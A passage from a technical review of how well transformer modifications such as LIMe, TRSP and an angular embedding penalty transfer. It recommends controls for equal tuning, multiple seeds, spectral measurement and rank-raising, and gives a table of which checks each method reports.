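A remedy that works in its own paper may fail elsewhere. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, used the same recipe to train a Llama-style baseline and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored them on 12 tests. Only two modifications scored significantly better than the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

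Zhao and colleagues found that a simplified version of hyper-connections scored 2.0 points below the baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues had found hyper-connections 1.9 points above the baseline on different tests, and the simplification may explain the difference.

1. **Give the baseline equal compute and tuning.** Report both operations and time, because LIMe's saving depends on which one counts. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for every model, which can disadvantage a method that needs a different learning rate. Trying the same number of rates for each model avoids this, and if the best rate lies at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow.

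2. **Train several seeds.** Three baseline runs of Zhao and colleagues had a standard deviation $s$ of 0.21 points. With $n$ runs of each model, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.17 points for three runs. The gap must then exceed about 0.47 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 19 changes tested at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%.

3. **Recompute the spectra without the first token.** Compute them again with all rows at unit length, both in the residual stream and in the vectors that the remedy changes.

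4. **Report task scores beside the spectra.** Prediction loss alone can mislead as well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model with sigmoid attention had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline but scored 16 points lower.

5. **Add a control that raises the rank by other means.** If the control reaches the same rank without the gain in performance, a higher rank is not enough to explain the gain. If it gains just as much, the proposed mechanism is unnecessary.

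Results from Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that larger batches or stronger weight decay can serve as the control for the unembedding matrix. For hidden states, a test can follow *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), which edits the strongest singular values in a direction estimated from training prompts and compares the effect with that of random edits of matched size.

| Step | LIMe | TRSP | Angular penalty |
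|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute and tuning | loss compared at equal compute; no separate tuning of the 1-billion-parameter baseline | three learning rates per method in fine-tuning, one when training from scratch | equal training steps; only the penalty's weight tuned |
| Several seeds | only in a side test of the router's learning rate | none reported | none reported |
| Spectra without the first token | no | no | no, but two of its three measures ignore vector length |
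| Task scores beside spectra | yes | yes | yes |
| Control that raises rank by other means | no | no | only frozen embeddings in the vector-output model |

Tokarchuk and colleagues tested their scores for statistical significance, but a test on one pair of trained models cannot show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The missing controls would take few resources to build at small scale. For LIMe, the control could be a standard model with a variance penalty on its value vectors, similar to the one in Seq-VCR, tuned until their entropy matches LIMe's. For TRSP, the control could replace the moving average with the token's own vector and keep the same gate, which strengthens the skip connection without mixing tokens. For the angular penalty, training a translation model with larger batches would show whether translation of rare words improves whenever their embeddings spread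 out, or only when the penalty spreads them.
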